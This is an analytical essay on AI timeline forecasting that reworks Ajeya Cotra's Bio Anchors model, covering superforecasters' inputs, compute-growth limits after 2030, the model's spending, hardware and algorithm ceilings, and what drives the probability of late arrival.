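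Algorithmic progress of 3.0-fold a year means a halving time of under eight months, which is shorter than anything in the range of 13 to 36 months available to her. Over ten years, that range gives between 1 and 2.8 orders of magnitude of algorithmic gain, while the observed rate gives 4.8. Replacing her single values with a distribution, as Hobbhahn wanted, would therefore have helped only if the distribution had extended well beyond the published evidence.

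GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and ten years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring effective compute to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP in 2030. In Bio Anchors, that is well past the short-horizon median and close to the genome median. Using the anchors' weights, the chance of arrival by 2030 would be very roughly a third, instead of 8%. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the model's original figure for 2031 as 10%. This correction assumes that efficiency gains measured on recent AI systems apply equally to a transformative one, which Cotra doubted.

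When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date of artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. This suggests that correcting the growth rate was enough to bring the model close to current forecasts without changing its structure.

The same mistake would matter less in a forecast made today. An error of 0.47 OOM a year adds up to 4.7 OOM between 2020 and 2030, but only 1.9 OOM between 2026 and 2030. That would still cut the invented model's near-term tail from 21% to about 6%. But an error that large would require growth to fall by almost half at once, while companies are still receiving hardware they have already ordered. A forecaster in 2026 also has several years of measured growth to work from, which Cotra did not.

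### Forecasts since then

In 2022 Cotra published a personal update that gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Two years earlier she had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. In terms of odds, the update tripled her odds of arrival by 2036 but raised her odds of arrival by 2050 by only half.

Several of Ajeya Cotra's reasons for shortening her timelines in 2022 concerned the low end of the distribution of compute requirements. She had previously pictured transformative AI as a model that could do almost any remote worker's job, but had come to think that automating most machine-learning research would be enough. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain would be enough. Separately, she raised her estimate of the compute available at the start of the forecast,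 because her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. Because she also lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative, part of the update comes from forecasting a different event.

Forecasts from late 2026 still differ widely about the next few years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

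Erdil's two figures describe different events, so they can't be plotted on the same probability curve. An intelligence explosion might lead to full automation within a few years, but full automation could also arrive gradually without one. Neither event is the same as transformative AI, although either would probably bring it about.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research enormously without any more computing hardware. Erdil described it as something like ten years of progress in six months. If algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year, ten years of algorithmic progress in six months would raise effective compute by 4.8 orders of magnitude.

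Adding a 20% chance of such a jump before 2030 to the invented model raises the probability of arrival before 2030 from 21% to 34%, but moves the median only about two years earlier, to late 2034. A 50% chance of a jump raises that probability to 54%, so the median also falls before 2030.

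## What sets the median date?

When the median date lies decades ahead, it depends on growth rates that nobody has observed yet. The Forecasting Research Institute took predictions about spending, prices and algorithms that a panel of forecasters had made in 2022 and entered them in Cotra's spreadsheet. The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The institute left her requirement distribution unchanged, so the whole shift came from the path of compute.

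### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

The predictions come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how three of the tournament's questions became inputs to the model. The questions covered the lowest retail price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

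The institute used the median answer for 2024 as the starting level. It then calculated a doubling or halving time from the change between 2024 and the question's last date, which was 2050 for prices and spending and 2030 for algorithms.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (3.8 × 10¹⁸ after her 2022 correction) | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time for the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
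| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time for spending on that run | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time for compute requirements, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra based her spending estimate on what a company could afford, while many superforecasters took the current cost of a large run and applied a modest multiplier. The largest technology firms held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values close to $1 trillion, and could perhaps borrow half their market value. Cotra concluded that by 2040 one of them could put hundreds of billions into a transformative project, including about $100 billion for the final training run. Reaching $100 billion from $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to double about every two years. Some superforecaster teams noted that training costs had stayed around $10 million for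 a few years.

The superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question was about a narrow image benchmark, a kind of evidence she had discounted.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
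| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows use the 5th and 95th percentiles that each superforecaster gave for every question. The aggressive row combines the low end for hardware prices with the high end for spending and algorithmic progress, and the conservative row does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two rows as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. If the three inputs vary independently, the interval is too wide, because all three would rarely reach their extremes together. But the individual ranges were too narrow. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was outside the superforecasters' range.

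Nobody in the tournament held the forecast in the third row. In a survey at the end, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth, as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The gap is too wide for the definition alone to explain, and Hadshar doubts that the forecasters would have accepted Cotra's requirement distribution. The exercise works best as a sensitivity analysis that replaces Cotra's view of compute growth with someone else's.

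### Starting level and growth

Hadshar names the doubling time of spending as the largest driver of the difference, followed by the halving time of prices. Hadshar doesn't list the lower starting cost, although $35 million is almost 30 times less than $1 billion.

The starting gap in spending is log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 35), or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), and its contribution to the total gap stays the same as long as both paths grow at constant rates. Slower growth adds a second gap, which starts at zero and widens each year by the difference between the growth rates. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows 0.120 OOM a year, and spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows 0.036, so this second gap widens by 0.085 OOM a year.

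By 2030, slower growth lowers spending by 0.4 orders of magnitude, and the lower start accounts for 78% of the spending gap. By 2050, slower growth lowers spending by 2.1 orders of magnitude, and the lower start accounts for 41% of the gap. If Cotra's spending doubles every two years, as in her spreadsheet, the lower start accounts for 72% of the gap in 2030 and 34% in 2050. Applying her spending ceiling of 1% of GDP, about $500 billion in 2050, raises the 2050 share to 45%.

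The table also includes the other inputs. For Cotra, it uses a starting value of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, because her baseline probabilities match the 2020 spreadsheet, and a three-year halving time for algorithms.

| Reason for the superforecasters' lower compute | Gap in 2030 (OOM) | Gap in 2050 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting cost of the largest run | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slower growth in spending | 0.4 | 1.8 |
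| Price of compute | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Algorithms | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Total | about 1.4 | about 3.7 |

Slower price declines make no difference in 2030 because the superforecasters started with slightly cheaper compute than Cotra had in 2020, and her faster trend takes about five years to catch up.

The 2030 total agrees with an earlier result from Cotra. A shortfall of 1.4 OOM lowers the near-term tail by 5 points, or about 3.5 points per OOM. She got the same rate when she raised current spending a hundredfold for her interview with Filan.

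Dividing the shortfall in the superforecasters' path by its growth rate gives the delay after Cotra's median date of 2052. In that year their path is just under 4 OOM behind. Their fast algorithmic progress has by then reached the model's limit on total algorithmic gains, which is 3 OOM for the medium-horizon anchor, so the remaining growth is 0.036 OOM a year from spending and 0.073 from prices. Covering 4 OOM at the combined rate of 0.11 OOM a year takes about 36 years, which puts the median at 2088, close to the spreadsheet's 2090.

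The same limit explains why the algorithm question mattered so little. As a check, the institute lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years to allow for the narrow benchmark, and the outputs hardly changed. The medium-horizon anchor reaches its 3 OOM limit in about 2041 with the shorter halving time and about 2052 with the longer one, both long before 2090.

Changing one spending input at a time shows that the median depends much less on the starting cost than on how fast spending doubles. With a $35 million start and Cotra's two-year doubling time, spending reaches about $400 billion by 2052, nearly her ceiling, so the median barely moves. Lengthening the doubling time to 2.5 years delays the median by only about three years. With a $1 billion start and the superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time, spending reaches only $9 billion by 2052, and the median slips by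 roughly a decade.

These separate delays add up to much less than the full 36 years, even with a delay for prices included. The inputs reinforce one another because each shortfall takes longer to make up when everything else is also growing slowly. Starting 1.5 OOM lower adds three years in a fast-growing model, but over thirteen years in one growing at 0.11 OOM a year.

### Which date moves most?

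The superforecasters' inputs lower the probability of arrival by 5 percentage points in 2030, 26 points in 2050 and 18 points in 2100, so the absolute change is largest in the middle of the curve. The relative change is largest in 2030, when the probability falls by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.3 in 2050 and 1.3 in 2100.

A third scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. For 2030 the odds go from 0.08 ÷ 0.92 to 0.03 ÷ 0.97, a fall of 1.0 in log-odds. The fall is 1.2 for 2050 and 0.9 for 2100. These falls are close enough that rounding in the probabilities could change their order. If the 3% were 2.5% before rounding, the 2030 fall would also be about 1.2.

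Percentage points are the right unit for calculating an expected loss. Log-odds are better for judging how strongly two sets of inputs disagree, because differences in log-odds don't automatically shrink near 0% and 100%. A claim that some input "mainly affects the median" can therefore be true in percentage points and false in log-odds, so a modeller should say which scale it refers to. Inputs that take effect only after 2030 are an exception, since they leave the near-term tail unchanged on every scale.

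### Cotra's own range

In 2020 Cotra also gave conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast. She meant them as the limits of what she found plausible, and they are not a formal confidence interval.

| Setting | By 2036 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |

The conservative median is 40 years later than the best guess, and the aggressive median is only ten years earlier. Most of this asymmetry comes from the shape of the compute path. For much of the period before 2050, effective compute in her model grows by 0.3 to 0.4 OOM a year, so bringing the median forward by ten years takes an advantage of 3 to 4 OOM. Once spending reaches its ceiling and the other trends run down, growth drops towards 0.1 OOM a year. A disadvantage of 3 to 4 OOM then costs 30 to 40 years. The two settings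 could be about equally far from the best guess in compute and still be very unequal in years. (This is only approximate, because a cautious or a bold view of the growth rates changes the speed as well as the distance.)

The asymmetry is reversed for the probability of arrival by 2036. The aggressive setting raises that probability by 27 percentage points and the conservative setting lowers it by 16, partly because it was only 18% to begin with. The conservative setting changes the odds more, dividing them by 11, while the aggressive setting multiplies them by less than 4.

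The superforecasters' median inputs gave a median date of 2090 and a 60% chance of arrival by 2100. Both figures match Cotra's conservative setting, which was at the edge of the range she had already thought defensible.

### From long-run growth to growth after 2030

Spending and prices have since moved faster than either side assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate it doubles in under seven months, whereas Cotra assumed two years and the superforecasters 8.4. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The superforecasters' starting level was also too low. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but 80,000 Hours puts the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $40 million.

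The cost of a training run can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, however. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has projected that models at the scale expected around 2028 would cost about $10 billion to train. If that cost then grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $120 billion in 2030, $1.5 trillion in 2032 and $18 trillion in 2034, which is more than half of America's GDP.

The period of uncertain growth is different for forecasts made now than for those made in 2022. Compute up to about 2030 is fairly predictable, so when the median falls after that year, the uncertainty is mostly about growth in the 2030s.

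In the invented model, 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute remain at the start of 2030. The table shows how long it would take to gain them at three rates of hardware growth. It assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to hardware growth, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, and starts from the 2020–2025 rates of 3.6-fold for hardware and 3.0-fold for algorithms.

| Training compute after 2030 | Effective compute (OOM a year) | Years to cover 2 OOM | Median date |
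|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as in 2020–2025 | 1.03 | 1.9 | late 2031 |
| 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth in new chip capacity | 0.74 | 2.7 | late 2032 |
| 1.5-fold a year, a plausible limit from chipmaking equipment | 0.33 | 6.1 | early 2036 |

The proportional slowdown in algorithms is a strong assumption, and Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version without it, in which researchers' labour is a second input to algorithmic research:

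growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth of experimental compute + α × growth of labour]

where α is the weight on labour, λ governs how far extra research input speeds up progress, and β governs how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour slows down along with compute, the result is the same as before. If α is one half and labour keeps growing at the old rate of compute, a drop in hardware growth to 1.5-fold leaves effective compute growing by about 0.49 OOM a year instead of 0.33. The last 2 OOM then take four years instead of six.

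How much growth in the 2030s affects the median depends on how far the median lies beyond 2030. Benjamin Todd's forecast for 80,000 Hours gives a rough idea. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He puts about 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on AGI arriving before 2036 but after progress has begun to slow, and 30% on everything else. The median then lies ten percentage points into the second scenario. But he also says that the percentages can easily move by 25 points from day to day. At 65% on the fast scenario, the median would fall before any slowdown, and growth in the 2030s would no longer affect it.

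### Why growth may slow

Much of the recent growth has come from giving frontier AI a larger share of finite resources. Several of these shares are now so large that the 100% limit is only a few years away.

The median date depends partly on how long training runs can get. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Training compute for language models has grown 5-fold a year, but would have grown about 3.6-fold without longer runs. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the limit on chips sooner.

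In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, a single run would need all the world's capacity sometime between 2030 and 2032. Growth in training compute has to slow before then, since companies also need chips for experiments and customers.

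The leading labs' share of the world's operational AI compute is also rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% after five. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You, who wrote the analysis, thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

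Chip manufacturing faces a similar limit. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chips already take around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. Todd thinks it possible that ASML, working at full capacity, could raise world chip production by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips getting 30% more efficient each year, compute would then grow about 50% a year, as in the last row of the table above.

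Even a well-funded company has to wait for new computing capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that the wait grows with the budget. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, existing chip factories may no longer be enough, and building a new one takes four to five years.

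Longer waits also slow investment decisions. Few investors would commit to a thousandfold expansion in one step without knowing what it will earn. They're more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide on the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last to show results. Epoch AI projects a five-year delay in reaching a trillion-dollar cluster. If growth starts from OpenAI's $15 billion of compute in 2025, that delay halves the average rate from about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year to 0.18.

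Some forecasters and companies already expect slower growth. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, power capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030, but experts disagree about how sustainable it is after that.

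### Why growth may not slow

So far there is little sign of a slowdown among the leading companies. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest known data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

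Counting FLOP may also understate what the new chips can do. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. His index accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication, which often limit agents more than arithmetic does.

Figures for the whole industry are less clear. The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before the next generation of chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Any further growth in spending would then have to come from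 borrowing, new investors or higher revenue.

Higher revenue is the main reason to think that growth could continue. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion a year, and its growth has sped up from 3-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Even if revenue only tripled each year, it would reach about $10 trillion around 2030. Companies earning that much could pay for trillion-dollar clusters and spend two or three times as much on electricity, which is a small part of the cost of running AI. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years was $150 billion, so there is room for a large increase.

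Todd expects progress to slow unless AI systems become useful enough, between about 2028 and 2032, to pay for their next round of training and do part of the research. He also points out that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, such as reasoning models when larger pretraining runs seemed disappointing. New methods could keep capabilities rising while hardware slows, though this would count as faster algorithmic progress rather than more compute.

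Lead times can shrink too. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is typical. A government could speed up construction with a crash programme, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI considers these possibilities and still expects a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one than in its central estimate.

Growth figures from 2026 can't settle the matter, because both sides expect rapid growth until about 2028. AI's share of chips, factories and cash can rise quickly until the supply runs out. Orders for lithography machines and new factories in 2027 and 2028 would be better evidence, because a factory that takes four to five years to build must be under way by then to make chips in 2032.

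The delay also limits how much high revenue can help in the near term. If AI companies earn trillions in 2029 and order new factories, most of the chips would arrive after 2033. Growth could therefore slow for several years before recovering, and a median in the early 2030s would fall in the slow years. Revenue would shorten the wait only if the industry expanded its factories before the money came in, or if existing factories could produce much more.

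A forecaster who is unsure whether growth will slow can combine the cases. The fastest and slowest rows in the table have medians in late 2031 and early 2036. Giving them even odds puts the combined median at the end of 2032, earlier than the average of the two dates, which is the start of 2034. As with the two growth paths in the previous section, the combined median comes when the average of the two paths reaches the median requirement. The average path grows 0.68 OOM a year, so it covers the 2 OOM in 2.9 years. Even odds of a severe slowdown delay the median by about one year, compared with more than four years if the slowdown is certain.

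## What sets the probability of arrival after 2060?

A slowdown around 2030 can delay the median date by years without changing the late tail, which depends only on how much compute there is in 2060:

late tail = 1 − F(e(2060))

If compute has reached its ceiling by 2060, as it has in the invented model, the probability depends only on the height of the ceiling and the share of the requirement distribution above it, and no longer on the growth rates.

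Uncertainty about the ceiling makes this tail thicker. Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be 10³⁴ or 10³⁸ FLOP, instead of certain to be 10³⁶. The lower ceiling leaves 34% of the probability out of reach and the higher one about 2%, so the late tail averages 18%, up from 11.5%. The median date stays the same.

### The limits in Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors limits spending on the largest training run to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of the role of hardware in the model, traces this figure to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took around 0.5% of American GDP for four years. Cotra expected AI to be worth more than either, so she allowed up to 1% for up to five years. GDP grows 3% a year in the model, so the limit rises from about $240 billion in 2025 to $2.2 trillion in 2100.

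Hardware can improve until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 million times the model's figure for 2025. Better algorithms can cut the training requirement by at most 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 3 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 4 for the long-horizon anchor and 5 for the evolution anchor. The limits are larger for harder problems, where researchers should have more room for improvement.

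The 10% weight on "none of these" also adds to the late tail, but the model's spreadsheet lowers it to 3% by 2100. This is probably because Cotra considered, besides steady algorithmic progress, the chance of a breakthrough that makes an impossible training problem feasible, as she explains in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. A fall from 10% to 3% over 75 years implies about a 1.6% chance of such a breakthrough each year. If the seven percentage points taken from "none of these" go to the six anchors in proportion to their weights, they add between five and six points to the probability of arrival by 2100.

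*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent relatively little time on any of the three inputs that have ceilings.

### When each ceiling takes hold

Spending starts 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) below its ceiling in 2025. It grows 0.150 OOM a year while the ceiling rises 0.013, so spending reaches the ceiling in about 17 years, in 2042.

This calculation treats each input as growing at full speed until it hits the ceiling and stops. In the model, however, all three inputs follow logistic curves, which look exponential at first and then level off gradually. For an ordinary logistic curve,

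level = ceiling × r ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the old trend divided by the ceiling. On the simple binding date r is 1, so the input has reached only half its ceiling. It gets to 90% when r is 9, which takes another six to eight years at these growth rates.

| Ceiling | Simple binding date | 90% of the ceiling | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, 2 OOM (lifetime, short horizon) | 2038 | 2045 | Median and late tail, both slightly |
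| Spending, 1% of GDP | 2042 | 2049 | Median and late tail |
| Algorithms, 3 OOM (genome, medium horizon) | 2045 | 2051 | Median and late tail |
| Algorithms, 4 OOM (long horizon) | 2052 | 2058 | Mainly the late tail |
| Algorithms, 5 OOM (evolution) | 2058 | 2065 | Late tail, slightly |
| Hardware, 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar | 2078 | 2086 | Only the dates within the late tail |

The dates for algorithms assume that the compute requirement halves every two years. With a three-year halving time, the simple dates run from 2045 to 2075. The corrected date for spending agrees with the "about 2050" that Cotra gave Filan. (If the logarithm of each input followed the logistic curve instead, growth would slow much earlier, and the hardware ceiling could already matter by 2060.)

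None of these ceilings can noticeably change the probability of arrival before 2030. The smooth approach to a ceiling also has little effect, because it never leaves an input more than a factor of two (0.3 OOM) below the value from the simple calculation.

The hardware ceiling only affects how the probability in the late tail is divided between arrival before 2100 and arrival later or never. It can't change the size of the tail, which includes every date after 2060.

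Recent growth has brought some of these dates much closer. If the largest training run costs $10 billion in 2028 and the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2031. Algorithms improved by 2.4 OOM between 2020 and 2025, more than the model's limit for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors over the whole century. At that rate, progress would pass the 5 OOM limit for the evolution anchor in about 2030. Either the limits were too low or, as Cotra suspected, gains on existing systems don't transfer fully to a transformative one.

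### The most compute the model allows

Multiplying the ceilings gives the largest training run in the model. In 2100 a developer can spend $2.2 trillion at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which buys about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic gains of 5 OOM raise the effective compute available under the evolution anchor to about 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, twice that anchor's median of 10⁴¹.

The table compares effective compute with the median requirement of each anchor. A positive number means that compute has passed the median.

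| Anchor | Weight | Gap in 2060 (OOM) | Gap in 2100 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | +7.6 | +10.3 |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | +4.6 | +7.3 |
| Genome | 10% | +3.2 | +5.9 |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | −0.4 | +2.3 |
| Evolution | 10% | −2.5 | +0.3 |

By 2060, compute has passed the median requirement of every anchor except the long-horizon and evolution anchors. It passes the evolution median in the mid-2080s, just as hardware stops improving, so the probability under that anchor barely rises above 50% afterwards.

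The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the late tail, which Epoch AI's published figures only place between 22% and 50%. Leaving algorithms aside, compute grows about 4.1 OOM between 2050 and 2100, including 1.4 OOM before 2060. If the 31 points of probability in that half-century are spread evenly over the 4.1 OOM, about ten fall in the 2050s. The probability of arrival by 2060 is then about 57%, which leaves a late tail of a little over 40%. Roughly half of the tail is arrival between 2060 and 2100, and the rest is arrival after 2100 or never.

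One of the main questions behind the late tail is whether training needs long horizons. Cotra thought it might, because transformative work could depend on abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. She also expected that a long-horizon model would have to run thousands of times per second during training, because at human speed a training episode of one subjective year takes a year. A model running a thousand times faster than a person would finish that episode in about nine hours. A developer who could pay for 10³⁸ FLOP might still be unable to run them in the right order fast enough, and the affordability curve doesn't include that delay.

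The evolution anchor may be too low. Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems, but *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms in an environment, so there is no reason to count only neurons. On this view, a true upper bound would require simulating the organisms and their surroundings at the level of molecules. The post assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a further factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, one calculation per atom per second and 10¹⁶ seconds. These multiply to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, although the post gives 10⁷⁰. Both figures are far above the ceilings.

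If the compute required by the evolution anchor were permanently out of reach, the probability of arrival by 2100 would fall only from 78% to about 73%, because the anchor has a weight of 10% and contributes about five points. According to the post, there is little reason to expect that developers will ever need that much compute, since the human brain already provides a working example to build on.

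*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* separates the compute needed to run such a system from the compute needed to find it. By its estimate, training compute budgets have only recently become large enough to run a program as efficient as the one the human genome encodes. The high compute requirements in Bio Anchors come from the search for that program, and nobody knows how much more efficient than evolution that search can be.

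### Does the late tail depend on Moore's law?

Moore's law originally meant that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the steady fall in the price of computation. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors adds little to the assumption that this fall will continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can afford almost any amount of computation, including enough to rerun evolution.

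Nostalgebraist supported the objection by changing the hardware ceiling and reading off the probability of arrival by 2100.

| Total hardware improvement over 2020 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold, close to Cotra's assumption | 78% |

Each order of magnitude (OOM) of hardware improvement adds about six or seven percentage points, and the ceiling leaves room for seven OOM, so the combined effect is large. The 34% in the top row comes from spending and algorithms alone.

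Cotra could name sources for only part of the improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists these sources for roughly the next 20 years. More efficient transistors give a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning give a factor of 6. Chipmakers can spread research costs over more years once designs change more slowly, which gives a factor of 2. Buyers can likewise spread the purchase price over a longer chip life for another factor of 2, and larger scale with more specialised chips gives a final factor of 2.

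Together these give a 144-fold improvement, a little less than the 256-fold that a 2.5-year halving time implies over 20 years. Interpolating between Nostalgebraist's figures for a 144-fold improvement gives about a 47% chance of arrival by 2100, so the median does not fall this century. The remaining 31 percentage points depend on almost 5 orders of magnitude of improvement with no identified source. According to the review, Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

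Two things make an early end to the trend somewhat less likely. Three of the five factors, which together make an eightfold gain, come from mature technology getting cheaper to make and use, and two of those three depend on slower progress in chip design. The industry could also move to a different technology such as optical computing, which Epoch AI lists among the possibilities that Bio Anchors ignores.

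The cost of chip factories points the other way. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. On those trends, one factory would cost as much as the world's entire annual output in about 2080, close to when Cotra's hardware trend reaches its ceiling.

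Growth would have to stop long before that. If nobody will spend more than 1% of world GDP on a single factory, factory costs reach that limit around 2047. If the hardware trend ended then, the chance of arrival by 2100 would be about 54% (again interpolated from Nostalgebraist's figures) instead of 78%. Compute could also get cheaper in ways that don't require more expensive factories, so this calculation is better treated as a reason to doubt the trend than as a forecast.

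Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the Moore's law assumption is one of many that any forecast makes, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He also thinks artificial general intelligence is on track to arrive before hardware progress breaks down, so the objection matters very little.

This is a good defence of the median but not of the late tail. If the median date is in the 2030s, hardware prices in the 2060s can't affect it. But the late tail covers the cases in which AI does not arrive early, probably because the requirement is much higher than Alexander expects. In those cases, decades of falling hardware prices could determine whether AI arrives in 2075 or never.

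### Causes of late arrival that the models leave out

A compute model treats AI as having arrived once a developer can afford the training run. Anything else that could prevent arrival has to be added separately. The simplest way is to let b be the probability that something other than compute blocks transformative AI indefinitely:

P(arrival by t) = (1 − b) × F(e(t))

In the invented model, setting b to 20% raises the late tail from 11.5% to 29%, lowers the near-term tail from 21% to 17%, and moves the median from 2036.7 to 2039.3. If b is above about 43%, there is no median date, because the total probability of arrival stays below 50% even with compute at its ceiling.

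The most discussed candidate for b is a missing insight. Alexander writes that most people who still expect arrival after the 2040s think current methods will prove fruitless. *Examining Evolution* describes one version of this view, in which the human brain has some property that today's systems lack. Perhaps the brain is more heterogeneous or more parallel, or needs different kinds of input. The post concludes that, if so, nobody can say much about timelines except that they are long.

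Such a block need not be permanent, since researchers would keep looking for a way around it. If b starts at 20% in 2026 and shrinks at the 1.6% a year implied by Cotra's falling weight, the late tail is 22% instead of 29%. Yudkowsky used the same point to argue for earlier dates, because he expected researchers to find better methods sooner if the current ones would succeed only in the 2050s. So far researchers have not needed better methods because, as Alexander notes, progress has mostly followed the scaling trends.

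The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the stronger the evidence for a block. Assuming no breakthroughs, a forecaster who starts with b, the probability of a block, at 20% should raise it to 33% if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the median date of 2036.7, and to nearly 70% if it still hasn't arrived when compute reaches its ceiling ten years later. Someone who thinks a missing insight is unlikely today may therefore have good reason to think it likely in 2047 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then.

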